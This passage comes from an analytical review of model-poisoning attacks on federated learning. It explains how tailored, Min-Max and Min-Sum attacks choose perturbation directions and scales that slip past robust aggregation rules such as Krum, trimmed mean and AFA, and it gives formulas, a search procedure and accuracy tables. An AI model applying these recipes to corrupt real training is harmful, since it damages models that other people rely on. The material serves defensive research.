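Rejection by loss cancelled the attack on trimmed mean and the median, but rejection by error did not, and it made the median perform worse. Loss can reflect much smaller differences than the error rate, which on 100 images can only change in steps of one percentage point. Leaving out one client in 100 will often not change the error rate at all, so the server has little information for choosing which clients to reject and may remove honest ones.

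Neither measure works well with Krum because the malicious models are almost the same. If the server leaves one out, Krum picks one of the 19 others and the aggregate hardly changes, so each malicious client looks harmless on its own.

Rejection can also increase error when the attack was designed for a different aggregation rule. Under the Krum attack, trimmed mean's error rose from 0.15 without rejection to 0.18 with rejection by loss. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to removing benign models, and warn that the defences also slow learning from new data, because an honest client with unfamiliar examples may look malicious.

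### The reply with very large updates

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argued that these defences are "fundamentally broken". Their attack needs no search, because every malicious client adds an arbitrarily large vector to the average of the benign updates it knows.

Suppose a server scores each of n clients by comparing the Multi-Krum aggregate with and without that client's update, and m of the clients are malicious and send enormous updates. With everyone included, Multi-Krum discards the m malicious updates and averages the n − m benign ones. If the server leaves out a malicious client, Multi-Krum discards the other m − 1 malicious updates and one benign update, which leaves n − m − 1 benign updates to average. If the server leaves out a benign client, Multi-Krum discards all m malicious updates and again averages n − m − 1 benign ones. All the aggregates are nearly the same, so all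 the clients get nearly the same score. The server then has to remove clients more or less at random, so some malicious clients survive, and a single enormous update is enough to ruin the model.

They tested the attack on a defence that scores clients with trimmed mean and combines error and loss. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.1% to 11.9%, about what guessing would give, and the attack did as much damage with partial knowledge as with full knowledge. It also reduced the model to guessing on the other datasets. The attack is much cruder than the original trimmed-mean attack, which the defence was built to stop. Against the same defence, the original attack lowered MNIST accuracy by 0.3 points with full knowledge and not at all with partial knowledge.

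But the argument holds only if the surviving updates reach the model at full size, as they do when the server takes their plain average. In the original design, the server still applies the robust rule to them. Suppose it uses trimmed mean, cutting 20 values at each end, and the union removes 40 honest clients and no malicious ones. The rule then drops all 20 enormous malicious values and the 20 highest honest ones, and averages the remaining 20 honest values. If the noise is normally distributed, the result is about 0.80σ too low, nearly twice the displacement without any rejection. This may well ruin the model over many rounds, but the displacement doesn't grow with the size of the malicious update.

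Many later papers test another design under the same name. *AGRAMPLIFIER* (2023) and *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) describe a server that evaluates each client's model on the validation set, without comparing aggregates. *Beyond Denial-of-Service* also describes the union as removing only clients that look abnormal on both measures, which is the opposite of the original. Evaluating models individually would immediately expose an enormous update, since nothing masks its effect. *AGRAMPLIFIER* also found that this kind of test stayed effective when the validation set was unrepresentative, because honest models still made accurate predictions on it.

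## Searching for the largest perturbation a known rule accepts

To attack Krum, Fang and colleagues fixed a direction and halved the step along it until Krum accepted the result. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr extended this to any rule the attacker can run locally. Their attacker chooses a direction to suit the task, then searches for the largest step the rule accepts rather than stopping at the first accepted one. They presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2021, with tests on seven defences.

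### One unknown instead of a million

In its general form, the problem leaves the attacker free to choose both the direction p and the scale γ:

maximise ‖ḡ − F(u, …, u, gₘ₊₁, …, gₙ)‖

where u = ḡ + γp

Damage here is the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. When the attacker has full knowledge, ḡ is the average of the honest updates of all n clients, including those the malicious clients would have sent if they had followed the protocol.

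Gradient methods are of little use on this problem. Krum returns one of the submitted updates, so a small change to u usually either has no effect, when Krum is returning an honest update, or moves the output by the same amount, when Krum is returning u. The attacker needs to find where Krum switches between the two, but the output jumps there and has no derivative. Trimmed mean doesn't jump, but it has a kink wherever a malicious value overtakes an honest one in the sorted order. With 40 honest clients and a million parameters, there are 40 million such kinks.

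Once the direction p is fixed, the attacker can find the scale γ by trial. Fixing p also repairs a weakness in the objective, which measures distance without distinguishing forward from backward movement. Fang and colleagues had found that such an undirected goal fails against trimmed mean and the median. If p points against honest training, a larger γ means a larger backward movement.

### Three candidate directions

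Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider three directions. In the example column, the model has two parameters, the honest average is (0.3, −0.4), and the honest updates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Direction | p | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse unit vector | −ḡ/‖ḡ‖ | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Inverse standard deviation | −(σ₁, …, σ_d) | (−0.1, −0.2) |
| Inverse sign | −sign(ḡ) | (−1, 1) |

Earlier attacks had already used all three directions. Inner product manipulation uses the inverse unit vector, LIE uses the standard deviations, and directed deviation uses the signs. The inverse unit vector pushes hardest on the parameters that training is changing most. The inverse standard deviation pushes hardest on the parameters where honest clients' updates differ most, because a shift there is harder to notice. It does not depend on the direction of training, and in the example it makes the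 second parameter's negative average more negative.

The three vectors have very different lengths, so their values of γ aren't comparable. By the estimate used for earlier attacks, Krum with ten malicious clients among 50 accepts an update up to about 1.27σ√d from the honest average. If all parameters are equally noisy, the largest accepted γ is then about 1.27σ√d for the inverse unit vector, 1.27 for the inverse standard deviation and 1.27σ for the inverse sign.

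The choice of perturbation direction can determine whether the attack works. On MNIST with Krum, an attacker with partial knowledge raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points when using the inverse unit vector, but lowered it by 24.1 points when using the inverse sign.

The rise makes sense if we write out the malicious update for the inverse unit vector:

u = (1 − γ/‖ḡ‖) · ḡ

If the average is longer than the distance Krum tolerates, γ stays below ‖ḡ‖ and u still points in the right direction. Because u is based on an average over many clients, it is also much less noisy than the single honest update Krum would otherwise have returned. The attack then makes Krum behave like a form of averaging, which is an improvement on MNIST, since Krum reaches 88.6% without an attack and Multi-Krum reaches 96.1%. The update may well reverse later, when the gradient has shrunk, but attack impact is calculated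 from the best model of the whole run. LIE similarly raised accuracy under Krum by 15.8 points on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to regularisation by small noise.

The inverse sign uses the same distance to reverse every parameter whose average is smaller than γ, regardless of the length of the whole vector. The MNIST runs also used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This may have increased the effect of the many small reversals.

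The most damaging direction depended on the dataset and the aggregation rule. On MNIST, the inverse sign also did best against the other rules, by 3 to 15 points. On Purchase, the inverse unit vector did best against every rule and lowered accuracy under Krum to the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, the inverse unit vector did best against Krum, and the inverse standard deviation did best against the other rules. With Multi-Krum and AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the inverse standard deviation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 36.8 points, compared with 16.3 for the inverse sign and 14.2 for the inverse unit vector.

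*XFED* reports that the inverse unit vector is consistently stronger than the inverse sign across datasets, networks and rules. It attributes this to the sign vector changing every parameter by the same amount, whether or not the parameter matters to the current model. But its malicious clients don't cooperate, so each one reverses its own honest update instead of a shared average. These findings therefore don't refute the 2021 MNIST result, though that result may be specific to its set-up.

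### Rehearsing in a small federation

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have the attacker choose among the three directions by simulation, because it has to commit to one in each round and can't try them all on the real model. For example, an attacker that controls 20 of 100 clients has 20 clients' worth of honest data. It simulates a federation of 24 clients, in which 20 train honestly on that data and four are malicious. It trains this federation under the server's rule once with each direction, then uses the direction that does the most damage.

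The most damaging direction in rehearsal was also the most damaging in the real federation, across the rules, datasets and networks compared. This was true even on FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting and the attacker's data are less representative. The rehearsal takes three training runs with about a quarter as many clients as the real federation. The attacker can do it before joining the real training because it requires only the rule, the type of model and the attacker's own data. The rehearsal only ranks the three candidates, and the paper leaves the search for the best possible direction to future work.

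### The search for γ

For a given direction, the attacker needs a test that returns yes or no for each γ. For Krum, the test is whether Krum selects a malicious update when the attacker runs it on m copies of u and the honest updates it knows. The search then goes as follows:

1. Set γ to a large starting value γ₀, and the step to γ₀/2.
2. Build u = ḡ + γp and run the test.
3. If u passes, record γ and then raise it by half the step. If u fails, lower γ by half the step.
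4. Halve the step.
5. Go back to line 2, unless γ is now within a small tolerance τ of the last recorded value. In that case, return the recorded value.

Suppose the rule accepts any γ up to 7, and the attacker starts at 10 with a tolerance of 0.1.

| γ tried | Accepted? | Next γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | No | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | Yes | 6.875 |
| 6.875 | Yes | 7.188 |
| 7.188 | No | 7.031 |
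| 7.031 | No | 6.953 |

The last value is within 0.1 of 6.875, so the search returns 6.875, which is 98% of the limit, after six trials. The halving search of Fang and colleagues would have tried 10 and then stopped at 5, which is 71% of the limit.

As printed, the algorithm can only reach values of γ between γ₀/2 and 3γ₀/2, because its changes to γ are γ₀/4, γ₀/8, γ₀/16 and so on, which add up to no more than γ₀/2. If the limit in the example were 4, γ would fall towards 5 and never pass the test. Starting with a step of γ₀ would widen the range to between 0 and 2γ₀. The search also assumes a single threshold, with every smaller γ accepted and every larger one rejected. This is reasonable for Krum, because a larger γ moves u further from the honest updates.

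### What the attacker asks of each rule

The attacker needs Krum to output one of its m copies of u, but needs Multi-Krum to include all m copies in its average. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the version of Multi-Krum that reruns Krum after each selection. This version is harder to attack than plain Krum because each time a copy leaves the pool, the remaining copies lose a neighbour at distance zero. The last copy has no such neighbours left, so, like a lone malicious client, it can lie at most σ√d from the honest average by the same estimate. With ten malicious clients among 50, the server can average at most 27 updates. If ten of these are malicious, the aggregate shifts by 10/27 of σ√d, or 0.37σ√d, compared with 1.27σ√d under Krum.

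Under this estimate, an attacker who gives up one of the ten copies can move the other nine only about 3% further, so it is sound to require that the rule accept all ten.

For Bulyan, the attacker applies the same condition to the updates that survive the Krum stage and ignores the second stage, on the assumption that the malicious values are distributed so much like the honest ones that sorting each parameter's values can't remove them. For the inverse standard deviation perturbation, this fits the earlier estimate for LIE, in which a shift of 1σ moved Bulyan's output by about 0.7σ, compared with 0.37σ for Multi-Krum.

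AFA also builds a set of accepted updates, and the attacker again wants all its copies accepted. Muñoz-González and colleagues set the cosine-similarity cut-off ξ standard deviations from the median, and the server raises ξ after every pass to avoid rejecting honest clients.

Identical malicious updates weaken this test by inflating the standard deviation. Suppose a fifth of the clients are malicious and share one similarity value, while all the honest clients share another. The malicious clients are then exactly 2.5 standard deviations from the median, however far apart the two values are, so a server with ξ above 2.5 would never drop them. Variation among the honest clients' similarities inflates the standard deviation further, which leaves the malicious clients fewer standard deviations from the median.

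AFA permanently blocks a client once the estimated probability that the client's updates are mostly bad exceeds 95%. With a weak prior (α₀ = β₀ = 2 in Muñoz-González and colleagues' notation), five rejections in a row are enough, so an attacker has good reason to avoid being caught. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacker assumes that all clients have equal weights, and they expect the attack would be stronger if the attacker knew the true weights.

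Against trimmed mean and the median, the attacker maximises the distance between ḡ and the rule's output. The yes-or-no test then has to be something like whether this distance has grown since the last recorded γ. There is little to search for, since any γ that puts the malicious values beyond all the honest ones gives the same output.

The seventh defence tested, from Fang and colleagues, rejects updates based on error and loss. The attacker defeats it with arbitrarily large updates, without a search.

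### How much accuracy the rules lose

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran their tests with 20% malicious clients. They divided CIFAR-10 among 50 clients, MNIST among 100 and Purchase among 80, with iid data in each case. The Purchase task is to sort shoppers into 100 classes using 600 yes-or-no features. FEMNIST has 3,400 writers and 62 character classes, and the server samples 60 writers per round. The researchers trained two networks on CIFAR-10, AlexNet and the deeper VGG11. Each result is an average of three runs.

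The table gives the attack impact in percentage points under full knowledge, with directed deviation before the slash and the tailored attack after it.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Purchase | MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 21.8 / 43.6 | 21.1 / 49.1 | 6.0 / 61.3 | 20.5 / 33.9 | 18.3 / 30.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.6 / 36.8 | 8.5 / 32.5 | 13.7 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 18.6 | 34.5 / 78.8 |
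| Bulyan | 12.3 / 45.6 | 25.9 / 53.0 | 14.7 / 28.7 | 6.9 / 7.5 | 38.9 / 41.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.8 / 45.8 | 25.2 / 37.2 | 1.8 / 23.4 | 1.8 / 11.0 | 7.2 / 24.3 |
| Median | 12.9 / 40.9 | 24.7 / 34.5 | 0.2 / 11.0 | 1.7 / 4.4 | 2.7 / 30.2 |
| AFA | 7.0 / 47.0 | 10.2 / 42.3 | 1.5 / 3.4 | 0.7 / 2.5 | 6.2 / 77.0 |
| Rejection with trimmed mean | 8.9 / 56.3 | 14.8 / 64.9 | 1.2 / 89.2 | 0.3 / 84.2 | 7.6 / 83.1 |

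On CIFAR-10, the tailored attack lowers accuracy by at least 32 percentage points under every rule with either network, while directed deviation lowers it by 7 to 26 points. Under Krum, the AlexNet model's accuracy falls to 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

If we call a loss of ten points or more a failure, all seven rules fail on CIFAR-10 with both networks and on FEMNIST. All but AFA fail on Purchase, and all but Bulyan, the median and AFA fail on MNIST. The total is 31 failures in 35 cases, compared with 18 for directed deviation. With a threshold of 20 points, the counts are 28 and 8.

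AFA's results vary the most across datasets. It loses only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 3.4 on Purchase, but 77.0 on FEMNIST, where its accuracy falls from 84.6% to 7.6%. This is probably because honest updates from different writers point in many directions, so their similarities to the average vary too much for malicious updates to stand out. Differences between writers can't be the whole explanation, because AFA also loses more than 40 points on CIFAR-10, where the data are iid.

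A server can't pick one best rule from this table, because the best rule changes with the data. Under the tailored attacks, Multi-Krum keeps the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 (30.8% with AlexNet and 42.9% with VGG11), AFA on MNIST (94.0%) and Purchase (88.3%), and trimmed mean on FEMNIST (62.4%). Multi-Krum's accuracy on FEMNIST is only 7.8%. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a different set of attacks and also finds that the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan each do well in some settings and fail in others.

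*Manipulating the Byzantine* reports in its abstract an advantage over earlier attacks of 1.5 to 60 times. These ratios depend heavily on how little the earlier attack achieved. In the table, directed deviation against the median on Purchase lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and the tailored attack lowers it by 11.0, a factor of 55, yet the model under the tailored attack still classifies 76.4% of shoppers correctly. The comparison is also uneven for Multi-Krum, Bulyan and AFA, because the earlier attack used against them was designed for Krum.

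### Where the gain comes from

For Krum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr credit the improvement to the finer search and the better choice of direction. Both are plausible.

They attribute the results for trimmed mean and the median to a better objective, which is to push the aggregate as far as possible from the honest average. This explanation is hard to accept, because Fang and colleagues' attack already puts every malicious value beyond all the honest ones, on the side opposite to the direction of honest training. When the tailored attack uses the inverse sign as its direction, it can do no more than that, whatever γ it finds.

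On CIFAR-10, the direction of the perturbation is a better explanation. Shifts along the inverse standard deviation accumulate, as LIE's do, whereas those of directed deviation partly cancel late in training. LIE's results are consistent with this. Under full knowledge, LIE lowered trimmed mean's accuracy by 22.8 points with AlexNet, compared with 15.8 for directed deviation, even though directed deviation moves each parameter as far as trimmed mean allows. LIE also beat directed deviation against Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the median, with both networks.

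On MNIST, the inverse sign was the best direction, so the two attacks on trimmed mean should have been nearly equivalent, but one lowered accuracy by 11.0 points and the other by 1.8. A larger displacement can't explain the gap. A difference in how the experiments implemented the attacks might, but until someone finds one, the gain on MNIST is weaker evidence for the method than the gain on CIFAR-10.

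### When the attacker can't see honest updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr single out Krum as the rule against which the attacker loses most by having only partial knowledge. The tailored attack's impact on Krum falls from 49.1 to 32.2 points on CIFAR-10 with VGG11, from 33.9 to 24.1 on MNIST, and from 30.0 to 2.9 on FEMNIST. (Their text gives a full-knowledge figure of 39.2 for MNIST, which disagrees with their table.)

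Attacking Krum requires a precise γ because Krum outputs a single update. If the attacker overestimates γ even slightly, Krum returns an honest update and the attack achieves nothing in that round. If the attacker chooses a smaller γ to be safe, the whole aggregate is less harmful. Knowing every honest update lets the attacker set γ just below the limit. Precision helps less against rules that average many updates, because they always include honest updates, which dilute the attack even when the attacker knows everything. Trimmed mean requires hardly any precision, and its losses on the iid datasets change by at most 1.2 points depending on what the attacker knows.

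With iid data, a poor estimate of ḡ does little by itself to weaken the attack. The average of ten honest updates is typically 0.32σ√d from the true average, which lowers the distance that Krum tolerates from 1.27σ√d to about 1.23σ√d. This fits the results for AlexNet, where the impact on Krum falls only from 43.6 to 43.1. On FEMNIST, the impact on Krum almost disappears, possibly because the malicious clients' handwriting is unrepresentative of the other clients'.

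The contrast between Krum and the other rules is less clear than the paper suggests. Partial knowledge also reduces the attack's impact on Multi-Krum from 78.8 to 57.1 points on FEMNIST, on AFA from 42.3 to 28.3 with VGG11, and on Bulyan from 45.6 to 34.6 with AlexNet. Even the reduced impact would make a model unusable for most purposes.

When clients' data are less alike, the attacker's estimate gets worse, but the server also finds it harder to tell malicious updates from honest ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used Fang and colleagues' scheme to divide MNIST and Purchase among clients, varying the non-iid degree from 0.1 to 0.9. All the attacks had more impact as the degree increased, even when the attacker had only partial knowledge, so the server's difficulty mattered more in these tests.

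### Five per cent of the clients

A fifth of all clients is a large share to control, but the tailored attack also worked against Krum with partial knowledge and only 5% malicious clients. It reduced the trained model to random guessing on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an impact of more than 43 points, and on Purchase, where guessing gives about 1% accuracy.

Having fewer malicious clients barely weakens the attack on Krum, because the attacker needs only one update to be selected. With two malicious clients among 50, the estimated limit on the distance is 1.02σ√d, not much less than the 1.27σ√d for ten. Under Multi-Krum, by contrast, a server configured for two malicious clients can average 43 updates. If both malicious updates are included, they shift the aggregate by 0.05σ√d, an eighth of the shift that ten can cause. Across all the rules tested, the attacks grew stronger as the malicious share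 rose from 5% towards 24%.

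## Min-Max and Min-Sum: attacks when the rule is unknown

The attacker in the previous section has to run the server's aggregation rule locally to tailor its update. A provider can prevent this by keeping the rule or its settings secret. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore included two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, in the same 2021 paper that do not require knowing the rule.

Most robust rules drop or weaken updates that lie far from the others, have an unusual length or follow a different distribution. A malicious update that stays inside the cluster of benign updates should pass most of these tests, even if the attacker doesn't know which one the server applies. Both attacks therefore move the malicious update as far from the benign average as the size of the cluster allows.

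### Two limits on distance

All malicious clients again send the same update, u = ḡ + γp. In Min-Max, the attacker takes the largest γ for which

maxᵢ ‖u − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

The malicious update is then no farther from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the attacker takes the largest γ for which

Σᵢ ‖u − gᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

The right-hand side is the largest sum of squared distances from any one benign update to the others. In both formulas, i and j run over the benign updates that the attacker knows. With partial knowledge, these are the honest updates of the attacker's own m clients.

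The attacker also has to choose the direction p without knowing the rule. It tests candidate directions against several rules and picks the one that does the most damage under most of them.

### Solving for γ directly

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr find γ with the same halving search as for the tailored attacks, but neither attack needs one. Let k be the number of benign updates the attacker knows, ḡ their average and V their mean squared distance from ḡ. For any vector x,

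Σᵢ ‖x − gᵢ‖² = k‖x − ḡ‖² + kV

With x = u, this gives kγ²‖p‖² + kV for the left-hand side of the Min-Sum constraint. With x equal to the benign update farthest from ḡ, at a distance R, it gives kR² + kV for the right-hand side. Cancelling the common terms leaves

γ‖p‖ = R

So the malicious update lies exactly as far from the average as the farthest benign update does, in whatever direction the attacker chooses. This holds as long as ḡ is the average of the updates in the constraint. The attacker only needs to compute k distances.

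Min-Max takes slightly more work. Let D be the largest distance between two benign updates, let p have length 1, and write aᵢ = ḡ − gᵢ. The condition for each benign update is a quadratic inequality in γ, with the solution

γ ≤ −⟨p, aᵢ⟩ + √( ⟨p, aᵢ⟩² + D² − ‖aᵢ‖² )

The smallest of these k limits is the answer. Finding D takes 1,225 distances for 50 updates.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *FedReview* that with the inverse unit vector, Min-Max and Min-Sum both send −εḡ, as inner product manipulation does, except that ε changes from round to round. They found Min-Max ineffective after five local epochs of training and attribute this to ε staying too small.

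Later descriptions of Min-Sum don't always match the original. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which uses both attacks as tests, describes Min-Sum as maximising the sum of distances under a limit, which is equivalent for a fixed direction. The formulas in *SoK* and in the paper by Zheng and colleagues differ more seriously, because they add up the distances over all pairs of benign updates instead of using the total distance from the most remote benign update to the others. If 50 benign updates were all equally far from their average, the formula in *SoK* would let the malicious update lie about ten times as far from that average as they do. Code that followed this formula literally would produce updates that any distance-based rule could easily reject.

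### Nine benign updates and two liars

Suppose the model has two parameters, x and y, and nine benign clients each send one point of the grid with x = 0, 1, 2 and y = −1, 0, 1. Their average is (1, 0). Two malicious clients know all nine updates and shift the average by γ in the direction (−1, 0), so they both send (1 − γ, 0).

1. The most distant benign updates are opposite corners, such as (0, −1) and (2, 1), so D = √8.
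2. The benign updates farthest from (1 − γ, 0) are (2, 1) and (2, −1), at a distance of √((1 + γ)² + 1). Setting this equal to √8 gives γ = √7 − 1 = 1.646 for Min-Max, and the malicious clients send (−0.646, 0).
3. The corners are also the updates farthest from the average, at a distance of √2. Min-Sum therefore gives γ = 1.414, and the malicious clients send (−0.414, 0).

The server now receives eleven updates and is configured to tolerate two malicious ones. The table gives the first parameter of the aggregate, which is 1 for the honest average. The second parameter stays at 0 throughout. Multi-Krum here scores the updates once and averages the best nine.

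| Rule | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Trimmed mean removes the two lowest values, which are malicious, and the two highest, which are honest 2s. The remaining values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which average 5/7. The extra length of Min-Max makes no difference, because both attacks put their values below every honest one.

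Under both attacks, Krum picks the benign update (0, 0), so the model doesn't move in this round even though the server selected no malicious update. With eleven clients, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. Under Min-Max, the score is 7.83 for (0, 0), 10 for (1, 0) and 13.38 for each malicious update. Under Min-Sum, the corresponding scores are 7.34, 10 and 10.51. The malicious updates lie just beyond (0, 0) and count among its nearest neighbours, which lowers its score. From the nine benign updates alone, Krum would have picked (1, 0).

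Multi-Krum does worse than the plain mean because it keeps both malicious updates and discards (2, 1) and (2, −1), the honest updates that would have offset them most. Min-Max then does more harm than Min-Sum because its malicious updates lie farther from the honest mean.

### Results against LIE

LIE was the strongest earlier attack that didn't require knowledge of the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared it with Min-Max and Min-Sum on the same tasks they used for their tailored attacks. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, where 10 of the 50 clients were malicious and saw only their own honest updates. The last column gives the impact of a tailored attack with the same partial knowledge of updates.

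| Rule | LIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Bulyan | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 45.0 |
| Median | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| AFA | 5.5 | 22.2 | 16.0 | 46.8 |
| Rejection with trimmed mean | 6.3 | 42.1 | 19.9 | 56.0 |

(For Bulyan, the paper's introduction credits an attacker with no view of the benign updates with impacts of 45.6 for the tailored attack and 44.5 for Min-Sum. According to the results table, those figures belong to the attacker with full knowledge.)

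On CIFAR-10, Min-Sum differs from LIE mostly in scale, because its direction is the inverse standard deviation, which is LIE's direction with the sign reversed. The squared length of this vector is V, so Min-Sum's γ is R/√V. This is at least 1, since the farthest benign update is at least as far from the average as a typical one. Min-Sum therefore shifts each parameter by at least one standard deviation. For 50 clients with 10 malicious, LIE's formula gives a shift of only 0.47σ in the preprint's version and 0.25σ in the corrected one.

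This accounts well for the order under trimmed mean. If honest values are normally distributed, ten malicious values at 0.47σ displace the trimmed mean by 0.16σ, and at 1σ they displace it by 0.31σ. The maximum displacement is 0.42σ, which occurs when all ten are beyond every honest value. LIE with a z of 1 or more, as used in the LIE paper's own experiments, would probably have come much closer to the new attacks.

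Not knowing the rule weakens the attack surprisingly little. Across five combinations of dataset and network and seven rules, the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum did more damage than the tailored attack in 13 of 35 cases with partial knowledge. On FEMNIST with Multi-Krum, Min-Max had an impact of 79.5 points, compared with 57.1 for the tailored attack. The tailored attack requires Multi-Krum to accept every malicious copy. This makes sense when all honest updates are equally noisy, but when they differ widely, a few very long updates can evidently do more harm. The tailored attack keeps a large advantage mainly against AFA on CIFAR-10 and against rejection by error and loss, which don't filter by distance.

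The attacker also does not need to see the benign updates. Min-Max did more damage to Bulyan with partial knowledge than with full knowledge on four of the five tasks, by as much as 8.5 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reversals to chance differences between training runs. Another possible reason is that the maximum distance between updates is usually smaller among ten updates than among 50, so the attacker with partial knowledge stays closer to the average and gets more copies past Bulyan's first stage.

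### Why Krum and the averaging rules respond differently

Again with partial knowledge, Min-Sum beat Min-Max against Krum on four of the five tasks and practically tied with it on Purchase. It also beat Min-Max against Bulyan on all five. Min-Max did better against Multi-Krum on all five, and against trimmed mean, the median and AFA on four of the five tasks each.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to Min-Max letting the malicious update go farther from the average than Min-Sum does. Krum outputs a single update, so a malicious update that goes too far achieves little. Multi-Krum accepts fewer Min-Max updates than Min-Sum updates, but it averages those it accepts, and their greater distance from the average more than makes up for their smaller number.

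They also describe Min-Sum's constraint as stricter, which holds in the grid but not in general. Suppose the benign values are 0, 0 and 3, with an average of 1, and the attacker pushes downwards. Min-Max stops at γ = 1, where the malicious value is 0 and its distance from the benign 3 equals the largest distance between benign values. Min-Sum allows γ = 2, because the malicious value can be as far from the average as the farthest benign value, which is 2 away.

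With the ideal noise assumed in the earlier estimates, the two attacks would produce the same malicious update. Every honest update would lie σ√d from the average and √2 · σ√d from every other honest update, so both constraints would put the malicious update σ√d from the average. Krum would accept it, since its limit with ten malicious clients among 50 is about 1.27σ√d. The different results for Krum, 13.7 and 30.2 points, show that real updates did not fit this assumption. Min-Max moves the malicious update farther than Min-Sum does when some benign updates lie on opposite sides of the average, as the corners of the grid do. This is more likely if honest clients disagree mainly along a few shared directions.

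Krum can then reject the malicious update because one client with an unusual batch can increase the distance each attack permits but has little effect on Krum's scores for other updates. Each attack sets that distance from the extremes of the cluster, whereas Krum scores an update by its distance to its nearest neighbours.

### Where LIE still wins

With partial knowledge, the better of the two new attacks beat LIE in all 35 cases. With full knowledge, it beat LIE in 34. The exception was Bulyan on MNIST, where LIE had an impact of 9.2 points, compared with 8.2 for Min-Sum and 4.8 for Min-Max.

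But an attacker who doesn't know the rule can't choose the better attack after the fact. With partial knowledge, Min-Max did less damage than LIE in six of the 35 cases, three of them against Krum. On MNIST, it lowered Krum's accuracy by only 0.7 points, while LIE lowered it by 9.4. Min-Sum did less damage than LIE in two cases, by 0.1 and 3.8 points. Min-Max did more damage than Min-Sum in 23 cases, so the attacker has to choose between a larger typical effect and a smaller risk of doing less damage than LIE.

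On CIFAR-10, LIE did better in a cross-device version of the tests, where the server sampled 10 of the 50 clients in each round. With partial knowledge, it beat both new attacks in 4 of 14 cases, two of them against Krum, but never by more than 1.2 points. In about a third of rounds, the sample contains at most one malicious client, whose update then has no identical copies to support it. A lone malicious update is more likely to survive if it deviates only slightly from the benign ones.

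Other test set-ups have produced different rankings. *FedGraM* used 500 clients, sampled a tenth of them per round and divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among them. With trimmed mean as the aggregation rule and 10% of clients malicious, accuracy was 57.3% under LIE and 61.1% under Min-Max. LIE was also the stronger attack with 5% and 15% malicious clients. Min-Max's weaker result can't be due to a longer shift in the same direction, which would displace the trimmed mean at least as much. The attacks may have used different directions, or LIE may have used a larger z. *SoK* found LIE, inner product manipulation and Min-Sum the strongest model poisoning attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with the larger network ResNet-18, random noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack did more damage.

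### Non-iid data widen the cluster

Both constraints measure the distance between whole vectors, so the attacker can move farther in one parameter when benign clients disagree more about another. If the grid's y values become −3, 0 and 3 while its x values stay the same, the largest permitted γ rises from 1.65 to 4.57 for Min-Max and from 1.41 to 3.16 for Min-Sum. The malicious clients then send an x value of −3.57 under Min-Max or −2.16 under Min-Sum, although every benign x value still lies between 0 and 2.

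The effect on the server depends on its aggregation rule. The plain mean of x falls to 0.17 under Min-Max and 0.43 under Min-Sum. The trimmed mean stays at 5/7 because it handles each parameter separately. Krum returns the honest average, (1, 0), under Min-Max because the malicious updates are now too far away to affect its output. Under Min-Sum, it still returns (0, 0).

Something similar seems to happen on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset. Each client there computes its update on all its data, so the updates differ only because the writers' data differ, not because of random batches. With partial knowledge, Min-Max lowered Krum's accuracy by 1.1 points and Min-Sum lowered it by 8.0. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that the malicious updates can be arbitrarily far from the benign ones on this dataset, so Krum easily discards them. "Arbitrarily" is too strong, since the spread of the benign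 updates still limits the distance. Against Multi-Krum, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 79.5 points, to 7.1%, and Min-Sum lowered it by 61.4 points. Multi-Krum selects many updates, so a malicious update that isn't selected first can still be selected later.

Krum isn't generally safe on non-iid data. Tripathi and colleagues point out that benign updates may form several groups, and that Krum may then select a malicious update placed between them. Suppose 40 honest clients form two tight groups of 20, each at a distance h from the overall average, and ten malicious clients send that average. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. An honest update has 19 neighbours in its own group, ten malicious ones at a distance h, and nine from the other group at 2h, for a score of about 46h². A malicious update has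 nine copies of itself and 29 honest neighbours at a distance h, for a score of about 29h², so Krum selects it.

The attacker can use this margin to depart from the average in a direction unrelated to the split. Krum accepts a departure of up to 0.95h. Min-Sum would produce a departure of h, slightly above that limit, and Min-Max would produce one of 1.73h.

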